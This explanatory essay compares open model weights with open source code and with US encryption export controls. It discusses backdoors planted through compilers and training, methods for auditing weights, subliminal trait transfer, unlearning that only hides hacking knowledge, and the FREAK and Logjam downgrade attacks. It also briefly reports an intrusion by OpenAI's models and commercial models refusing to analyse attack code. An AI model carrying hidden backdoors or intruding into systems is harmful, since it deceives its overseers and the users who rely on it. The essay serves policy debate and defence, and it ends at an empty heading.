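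### Thompson's compiler

Jia Tan exploited a gap between the code people could read and the package they installed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, had shown how large that gap can be.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added instructions to accept a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he made a second one. Programmers normally use the existing version of a compiler to compile the next. Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling a compiler and inserted both changes into the result. He could then delete them from the source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program would show no sign of the backdoor, but every new compiler built with the altered one would still add it to the login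 program.

David Wheeler, a security researcher, later developed a test for this. An auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden code, the final file should match it byte for byte. Other projects now set up their software so that several people can compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. These checks work because the source code is public and compiling it is repeatable and takes few resources.

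### Where weights fall

Weights look more like compiled code than source code, because a computer can run them but they carry no names or comments. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explained that researchers know the arithmetic inside a network exactly, but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in testingthewaters's *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), compared studying a model's internals to reverse engineering a compiled program into source code. Studying a model is harder in one respect, because nobody wrote source code for what it learned.

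The training data are the closest thing a model has to source code, and developers usually withhold them. Nobel and colleagues argue that this removes much of what made open source software work. If a model overuses the word "delve", outsiders can guess that the training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they cannot check. They cannot confidently suggest a correction to the developer, because they cannot predict its effects. They also cannot fully fork the model, because a new design would have to be trained from scratch. Nobel and colleagues compare the weights to a cake because nobody can recover the exact recipe from it.

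Wheeler's kind of test would be very hard to apply to a large model even if its developer published everything. Repeating the training can cost millions of dollars, and tiny differences in how chips round and add numbers usually lead to different weights. Training can also pass on traits, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. In subliminal learning, a model with a trait such as a preference for owls writes lists of numbers. A second model built from the same base acquires the trait after training on those lists, even though someone inspecting them would see only numbers.

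The comparison with compiled code also understates how easily weights can be modified. Developers usually change a finished model's behavior by fine-tuning it rather than retraining it from scratch, and anyone who has the weights can do the same. For many purposes, the weights are therefore the form of the model that even its developer would choose to modify. Nobel and colleagues are right that changing a model's design takes more than the weights, but most people who adapt a model don't want to change its design.

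Weights are also unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher can record every number the model computes while answering a question, then switch off one part of the model and run the question again. Anthropic describes researchers comparing two versions of a model much as programmers use "diff" tools to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Comparing models this way has exposed backdoors.

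*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports experiments on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, comparing each model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. An AI agent given these differences was significantly better at working out what the fine-tuning had taught than agents that could only question the model. But the traces of the fine-tuning largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary training text into the examples, and someone who wanted to hide a change could do the same. The method also requires an earlier version of the model for comparison, so it is of little use if the developer put the harmful behaviour into the original model.

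An audit can sometimes succeed without the model's training data. Anthropic built a system that describes a model's internal activity in English. AI agents using it to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than other methods and could succeed without the training data. Anthropic released versions of the system for popular open models, but it also used the system on its own closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, before that model's release. A developer can therefore inspect its weights without publishing them, but publishing them lets other people do so without needing the developer's permission.

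### Whom a correction protects

In this argument, "safer" can mean that a model is less likely to harm its users, for example by writing insecure code or carrying a backdoor, or that it is less likely to help them harm someone else.

Outside reviewers can do a lot about the first problem. Website operators wanted the fix for Heartbleed, and companies want models that write secure code. These users have a reason to switch when someone publishes a better version, although nothing forces them to replace their old copies. Misuse reverses this incentive. If reviewers discover that a model gives useful help with a weapon and the developer publishes a corrected version, a person who wants the weapon will keep the old one.

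Reviewers can still help reduce misuse by showing developers which safeguards fail, so that the next model has better ones. Nobel and colleagues accept this but note that a determined person could remove added safeguards for less than $200. Open source software offers little evidence about whether outside review reduces misuse, because its reviewers were mostly repairing flaws that endangered its own users. The July signatories treated its security record as a reason for confidence about AI safety in general, but the record supports only part of that confidence.

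### Reading neurons instead of code

Much of the difference between weights and source code would disappear if researchers could read weights nearly as well as programmers read code. Work published in autumn 2026 made this look more plausible. It concerns neurons, units in a network that each combine many inputs into a single number called an activation.

Researchers had largely stopped trying to interpret neurons individually. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the original network.

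In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early examples. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent or so had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

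Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix subjects began with one subject and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Others have tested parts of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that describing a model's computation takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In November, Cammarata's colleagues reported firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, its errors in predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of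 what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a separate model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

Anthropic published supporting results on 23 November in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, which have little in common, but it promoted the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

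All these experiments used models whose weights outsiders can download. That access is a benefit of open release, and even a company that keeps its own weights closed has used it. Small, harmless models would be only a partial substitute, because lessons from them may not fully carry over to larger ones. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each word or part of a word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

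The safety results are more modest than the headline percentages. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the job. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Defenders need to know that before they rely on such a safeguard, but the same finding could help someone recover the knowledge.

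### What inspection cannot yet certify

None of this lets an auditor certify that a model hides no harmful behaviour. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so even 2 to 4 per cent unexplained leaves between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, and a backdoor might need very few. A label for each neuron also doesn't explain what thousands of them do together. Cammarata acknowledges open questions about combinations, and much of a language model's computation happens in other components, which move information between words.

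Naming the job of a part is much easier than explaining how the whole produces its behaviour. This helps to explain how Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center could write that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of top models, despite Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects Hilton's reaction and others. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the post amounted to little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

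Researchers can also see meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Tigges and colleagues guard against this by testing whether their descriptions predict what neurons do on other text. But a phrase that none of the test passages contains could trigger a backdoor, and the neurons involved would look ordinary until that phrase appeared.

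The large laboratories have shifted their interpretability research towards narrower tasks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was turning away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, from trying to understand networks fully to work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring reasoning that does not appear in a model's written output. Explaining a known incident is easier than auditing a model to rule out every possible incident.

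Auditing is harder still when the developer has hidden something on purpose. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer of one simple kind of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover large language models, and nobody has shown that such a backdoor is practical in one.

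## United States controls on exporting encryption

Governments have mostly let compilers and open source programs spread freely, but the United States spent decades trying to keep ordinary encryption software from leaving the country. Encryption scrambles a message so that only people with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For much of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, spies and diplomats, and American regulations put it on the same list as missiles and tanks. By the 1990s banks, shops and individuals wanted it too. The dispute that followed is now known as the Crypto Wars, and opponents of restrictions on model weights often cite the export controls as an example of controls that failed.

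### Munitions and 40-bit keys

A National Research Council committee of lawyers, intelligence veterans and computer scientists concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that officials had two aims for the controls. They wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption so that intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages, though senior intelligence officials expected to lose much of that ability in the long run. They also wanted to know what companies were building. A company that needed an export licence had to show the government its product, which gave officials a chance to influence the design.

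The State Department ran the munitions list. It could take as long as it liked to decide on a licence and refuse one on very general grounds, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which ran a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses, had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners already sold an equivalent. Software companies therefore wanted their products on the Commerce list.

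From 1992, companies could get mass-market software onto the Commerce Department's less restrictive export list by weakening its encryption. The keys that scrambled the data could have no more than 40 bits (binary digits), and the public keys that two computers use to agree on such a key could generally have no more than 512. The limit for public keys was higher because they are attacked differently. An attacker can try 40-bit keys one by one, but breaking a 512-bit public key means solving a mathematical problem, such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. Programmers called encryption within these limits "export-grade".

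A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key would have taken it about 15 days:

2⁴⁰ keys ÷ 830,000 keys per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

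Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, but in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found one in under three days. No search of this kind can find a 128-bit key. The council's committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

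### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption for email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had broken the law by giving away a program that others then put online.

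Officials treated books differently from software. In 1994 they told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export a textbook containing complete encryption programs but would need a licence to export the same programs on a diskette. PGP's supporters used this difference. According to *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997), dozens of volunteers scanned the source code of PGP 5.0 from a printed copy and put the program on a server in Norway.

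The Clinton administration meanwhile looked for a form of encryption it could allow people to use. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, police with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and listen. The government made the chip voluntary but hoped its own large orders would make it a standard.

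In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption without giving police access to the calls. Every encrypted call included a block of data that police would need to identify the chip and recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police. Few people bought devices containing the chip anyway, and the government abandoned it.

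### From the State Department to the rule of 2000

After Clipper, the administration tried to trade export permission for access to keys. In 1995 it offered to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if the maker arranged for someone to hold copies of the keys. An executive order of November 1996 transferred control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could now export software with 56-bit keys if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. The government limited this concession to two years.

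Key recovery never became the world standard that the administration wanted. American software companies kept lobbying against the controls, and their foreign competitors were growing. In September 1999 the administration announced a much simpler policy, which took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the remaining requirements, which were a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

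A separate exception let programmers post freely available encryption source code on the internet without waiting for a review, if they sent the bureau the code or its web address by the time of posting. Exporters still could not knowingly send the code to embargoed countries, but posting it publicly did not count as doing so, even though people in those countries could download it.

### Encryption outside the United States

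By then encryption products were widely available outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 of them from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. The researchers classed the algorithms in at least 167 of these as strong, and judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software.

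A count of products is also poor evidence of how many people could protect themselves well. The National Research Council's committee had looked at material from an earlier version of the survey. The surveyors had brochures for more than 800 products but physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them. The brochures alone revealed serious faults. One British product accepted single-character keys, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" supplied by its maker. The committee had no reason to think that specialised American products were any better.

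The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Over half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into the general-purpose programs that most people used. Free programs such as PGP were easy to download but less convenient, and large companies were reluctant to depend on software without an established supplier. But major powers designed their own encryption, and some targets of American intelligence already used systems that nobody could break. The committee cautioned that foreigners might have neglected encryption even without the controls, since few Americans used it although no rule stopped them.

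The controls therefore seem to have worked on people who used whatever encryption came with their software, but not on people with a strong reason to hide. The U.S. Department of Commerce nevertheless officially found that its controls achieved their purpose, which it defined as denying exports that would harm national security or foreign policy. By that definition, refusing a licence is a success even if the customer then buys the same thing in Germany, as some did. According to a government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote, the German company Brokat won half of the European internet banking market after entering it with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers.

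### Criminals who used encryption

Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide evidence, and some did. Denning and Baugh, who surveyed investigators in 1997, estimated that police met encryption in 250 to 500 computer forensics cases a year in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. They expected the number to grow by 50 to 100 per cent a year. The FBI also reported that encryption defeated five communications intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996.

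Denning and Baugh (1999), in *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace*, report that most of the investigations they heard about succeeded despite encryption. Suspects gave up their keys, or police guessed a password or found other evidence. Japanese police, for example, read the encrypted records of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, after finding the key on a floppy disk. But campus police gave up investigating a professor suspected of trafficking in child pornography because they could not read his files, and American investigators could recover only part of the evidence in a fraud that had allegedly cost at least 300 victims more than $60 million.

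When the FBI began counting encryption cases in 1998, it found encryption in 12 of its first 299 forensic reports (4 per cent), slightly below its estimate of 5 to 6 per cent for 1996. Denning had been a prominent defender of the Clipper chip, so she had no obvious motive to make the problem look small.

Congress required the American courts' wiretap reports, starting with the one for 2000, to include how often police encountered encryption and whether it kept them from understanding what they intercepted. The table combines state and federal wiretaps.

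| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps that police could not decipher |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 22 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The first row comes from the U.S. Courts' *2000 Wiretap Report*, and the U.S. Courts figures for 2002 still showed no failures. In 2015 failures came to about a quarter of one per cent of 4,148 wiretaps, by The Intercept's calculation in *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). In 2025 they came to 28 per cent of the 1,735 wiretaps in the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The U.S. Courts figures for 2024 were higher only because judges authorised more wiretaps that year.

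PGP had been free for more than twenty years before encryption blocked many wiretaps. In 1997, Denning and Baugh predicted that the effect on police would depend on what companies built into popular products, because many criminals would not bother to install anything extra. Their prediction was roughly right. WhatsApp, for example, turned on encryption for all its users in 2016, so criminals who already used it got strong encryption without having to choose it.

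The older figures may understate the problem. FBI official Amy Hess objected that agents often do not pursue a wiretap if they expect the suspect to use encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). The figures also leave out ransomware, in which criminals use strong encryption to lock victims' files, and intelligence work, which was the main reason for the controls and remains mostly secret. Yet wiretaps are still useful to police. Arrests from them rose 3 per cent in 2025 even though the number of wiretaps fell 24 per cent.

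Little of this harm is evidence of what lifting the controls did. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength within the United States throughout the 1990s, so the controls affected American drug dealers only by weakening the products that companies sold both there and abroad. The marginal risk of the 2000 rule was the additional harm from letting those companies sell strong encryption abroad, and nobody has measured it.

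### What weak keys cost their users

The harm that the controls did to lawful users is easier to measure. Some of it affected Americans immediately. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but the version it offered over the internet had weak keys because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the downloaded version because it was more convenient to get. In another case, reported by the National Research Council, intruders copied papers and computer files from a multinational company's office in China. The export rules had hampered the company's use of file encryption there because a Chinese firm owned the site.

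The rules also caused a later problem because of how browsers and websites agree on encryption. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the methods it supports, and the server chooses one. In the 1990s, designers put export-grade methods on the list to comply with the American rules. Nobody needed those methods after 2000, but many servers still accepted them.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that requires control of part of the connection, for instance through a café's wireless network. When the browser requests ordinary encryption, the attacker changes the request to export-grade, and the server replies with a 512-bit public key. The browser should refuse a weak key it didn't request, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker can then work out the key's prime factors and read or alter the traffic. Servers often kept the same weak key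 until someone restarted them, so one calculation could expose many connections. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of the calculation at about $100.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust would accept export-grade keys of this kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the National Security Agency, and the FBI's page for public tips. The share of vulnerable servers fell to 6.5 per cent within a week. Most of them seemed to belong to a few large companies that deliver web pages for others, which could turn off the old methods for all their customers.

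Logjam followed two months later and did not depend on a browser bug. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes an attack on another way of agreeing on a key, which starts from a large, public prime number. The server signs the prime, but the signature does not cover whether the connection is export-grade, so an attacker can pass off a weak prime as the server's normal choice. Breaking a 512-bit prime took about a week of computing, but the researchers could then break each new connection that used it in about a minute, and most servers used the same few primes. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4 per cent of secure sites were vulnerable.

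In 2015, a server vulnerable to Logjam supplied code to a live online election in the Australian state of New South Wales. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) explains that the election's own server was well configured, but the voting page also loaded a script from an outside company whose server still accepted export-grade keys. An attacker who altered the script could have changed how the page behaved.

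In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, used another old protocol, whose export-grade methods sent all but 40 bits of the secret key unencrypted. About a third of HTTPS servers were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack.

These percentages measure how many servers an attacker could have exploited, not how many were actual victims. Browser makers and administrators who kept obsolete encryption methods for fifteen years are also partly to blame. But the weak methods existed only because of the export rules, and they put American users at risk along with everyone else. Adrian argues that a global network cannot give people different encryption based on their nationality.

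### Whether publishing code is speech

Some programmers challenged the controls in court, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered publishing software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or a paper describing the method. He sued and won, and in 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that his source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, not what it expressed. The panel replied that people write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run.

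The panel explicitly left compiled code out of its decision. It also objected to the licensing system, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion with no firm deadline or court review. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government let Bernstein publish before those judges ruled. The opinion has no legal force, although lawyers and judges still cite it.

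Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the government had good enough reasons for them. Neither case established a right to publish code regardless of what it does.

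In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others told NTIA that courts might apply these precedents to export controls on model weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor and co-author of *Open-Access AI*, disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), arguing that code is speech only when people use it mainly to communicate with one another. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way, and people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein also borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, almost any object would be speech.

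The best way to reply to Rozenshtein is to accept his test but dispute how he applies it. Researchers use weights to communicate. A claim that a certain neuron in a model promotes the word "John" means little to other researchers unless they can run the same model and check, so publishing the weights is part of publishing the result. Rozenshtein answers a version of this argument by saying that people still mainly run models rather than use them to describe things. His answer is convincing for a large commercial model that millions of people use as a product, but less so for a small model that a university releases with a paper.

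Another reply is based on the rights of users. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even if the game's compiled code is not itself speech, and that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. He thinks this seldom matters, because most people use hosted models. But a newspaper may be unwilling to send a source's documents to an outside company, and a researcher may need to alter the model. A hosted model is a poor substitute for these users, and most people's satisfaction with one does not determine what they are entitled to.

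Even if a court accepted these replies, the government could still win. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule against releasing models that gave serious help with biological weapons might also survive if it restricted no more speech than necessary. It would probably have a better chance if it set deadlines and allowed appeals, which the State Department's licensing system did not.

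### How far the case carries over to weights

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett argues that history has already shown that attempts to guard model weights will fail. He watched earlier attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films fail. His main example is Unix, whose owner, AT&T, gave universities the source code under strict legal terms. People largely ignored those terms, and by about 1995 the free system Linux had become a credible replacement. Muffett also notes that hobbyists were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers within two years of the first big leak of model weights.

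But DeepSeek had chosen to publish its model of that size, and AT&T had given its code to many universities. Muffett's examples show that an owner loses control once many outsiders have copies, which both sides of this debate accept. They are much weaker evidence that a company would lose control if it kept the only copies on its own guarded machines.

*America Should Out-Open China*, an essay by the American cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, relies more on the comparison with encryption. Criminals and hostile states would never have chosen the Clipper chip when they could get encryption without a government key. Coin Center argues that restrictions on AI would likewise restrict defenders but not attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models, the commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack code, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese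 open-weight model, on its own machines. Coin Center also suggests that Washington's 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models made foreign customers wary of American suppliers, which would help foreign competitors as the encryption rules had helped Brokat.

Much of this comparison is sound. Weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, and one copy abroad can supply everyone. The argument from foreign supply may be stronger now. In 1996 officials could find no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in, whereas in December 2026 the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months behind the best closed models. An American ban on releasing weights would not restrict that model, but it would deprive American users of American alternatives, much as the 40-bit limit left them with browsers that had weak encryption.

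The comparison is weaker on supply, because far fewer people can train a frontier model than could write encryption software. Anyone who understood a published encryption algorithm could write a program that used it. In 1995 a programmer fitted RSA, one of the most important algorithms, into a few lines of code, and people printed it on T-shirts. Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies making or selling encryption products. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of money, so only a few organisations can do it, even with a paper to follow. A government that wanted to slow the spread of the strongest models could deal with those organisations directly, or limit their chips, before any weights became public. This difference from encryption disappears once a developer publishes the weights.

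A more serious difference is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a capable model can also help with an attack. A criminal with PGP could hide a plan from the police but still had to carry it out. Ransomware is an exception, but the criminals still have to break into the victim's computers first. A capable model can help with that break-in, and open-weight models have already written working exploits. The record of encryption is therefore good evidence of what happens when criminals can hide better, but provides little evidence of what happens when they become more skilled.

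It took twenty years for encryption to block many wiretaps, which suggests that most criminals ignore a powerful tool until someone makes it convenient. It would be rash for advocates of open weights to assume a similar delay with models. Large models are also inconvenient to run at home, but companies began selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, and a beginner can ask a model how to use it, which was not possible with PGP.

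Coin Center accepts that open models will help criminals. It argues that concentrated power is more dangerous than "a handful of criminal syndicates", and that governments should punish bad conduct instead of controlling everyone's tools. Accepting that risk was reasonable for encryption, because the police had other ways to investigate and most of the cases that Denning and Baugh collected did not depend on breaking it. For model weights, it is reasonable only if the worst misuse will resemble the work of a criminal syndicate, and an engineered epidemic would be far worse than that.

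## Export controls on hacking software and on AI models

The American encryption controls rarely stopped anyone determined to hide their communications, but governments have since tried export controls on software again. In 2013 they applied them to spyware. In January 2025 the United States added the weights of some AI models to its export control list, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models that the company ran as a service.

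### Spyware and the rule of 2013

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the agreement among exporting countries that shapes the American control list, added tools for "intrusion software" to their control lists. They were targeting companies that sell spyware to governments, which use it to secretly read a person's phone or computer. Researchers had found FinFisher, spyware made by a British and German group, in emails to Bahraini activists. They had also traced spyware on a dissident's computer in the United Arab Emirates to the Italian company Hacking Team.

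The rule defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside. It controlled the equipment and software for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it. It did not control intrusion software itself, because anyone with an infected laptop would then have needed a licence to take it abroad.

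Many exploits make a program run instructions from outside, so the last item covered far more than spyware. A researcher in Texas who explained to a Korean manufacturer how to exploit a flaw in its phones might have been exporting controlled knowledge. A security company might have been doing the same if its staff in several countries worked together to stop an attack. Wassenaar's general rules exempt information that is already public, so on a strict reading, researchers could publish an exploit without a licence but might need one to tell only the manufacturer.

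Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was one of the American technical experts who helped renegotiate the rule. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the rule's language accidentally put vulnerability disclosure and incident response under export control and threatened defenders with catastrophic delays.

In the United States, the threat mostly did not materialize. The Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and never put that version into force. European governments applied the rule from the end of 2014, and security research there continued. But in Japan, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a 2015 contest that paid researchers for finding flaws in phones, citing the difficulty of complying with the local rules.

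In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Such exemptions are possible because the law can be based on who receives the knowledge and why, and regulators can easily distinguish a manufacturer repairing its phones from a secret police force.

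The rule's record against spyware companies is mixed. Italy at first gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it sell to many countries without seeking approval for each sale. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, which showed that its customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia. Within days, criminals added exploits from the leak to their own tools. Italy revoked the global licence in 2016 and required separate permission for each sale outside the European Union. Hacking Team's successor, Memento Labs, was still selling spyware to governments in 2025.

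Germany's case against the spyware company FinFisher got further. Campaigners filed a criminal complaint in 2019, after the company's spyware appeared on a website aimed at the Turkish opposition. Prosecutors searched its offices in 2020, and the group became insolvent and closed in 2022. In 2023, they charged four former managers with selling to Turkish intelligence without a licence. The charges are probably the rule's best result, though they came about seven years after the alleged sale.

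A licence requirement stops only the sales that a government wants to stop. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but bases its own controls on Wassenaar's lists, and it approved exports of NSO Group's spyware Pegasus, which several governments used against journalists. A government that does want to restrict a spyware company can target its offices and bank accounts, or stop it from sending customers the updates they need. Developers who have published code or weights may have no further contact with users for a government to cut off.

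### The weights rule of January 2025

The Biden administration announced its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold almost no developer had reached at the time. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and 18 partner countries. The general reason for such controls is that adversaries can use American AI to build up their own military and economic power (Cremean, 2026).

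The rule exempted published weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) offers a practical explanation: nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights after publication. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, also judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time.

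The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. This exemption follows the logic of marginal risk, because guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. Each strong open release would therefore have shrunk the set of controlled models. In December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones. With that gap, a rule like this would cover little more than the closed models from the most recent few months.

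*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, criticizes the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. This is less of a paradox if the aim was to keep secret weights secret, since published weights are no longer secret. Oddly, though, a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one data centre in, say, Brazil, but not to post them for everyone. The 2013 rule had treated exploits in much the same way. In both cases the law closely controlled private transfers but let whoever held the material decide whether to publish it, even though only publication was irreversible.

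On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the weights rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, so nobody found out how the rule would have worked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts the administration's reason, which was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement but had not made clear what it would contain or when it would arrive. In June 2026, Reddie described category 4E091 as still unenforced.

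### The order of 12 June 2026

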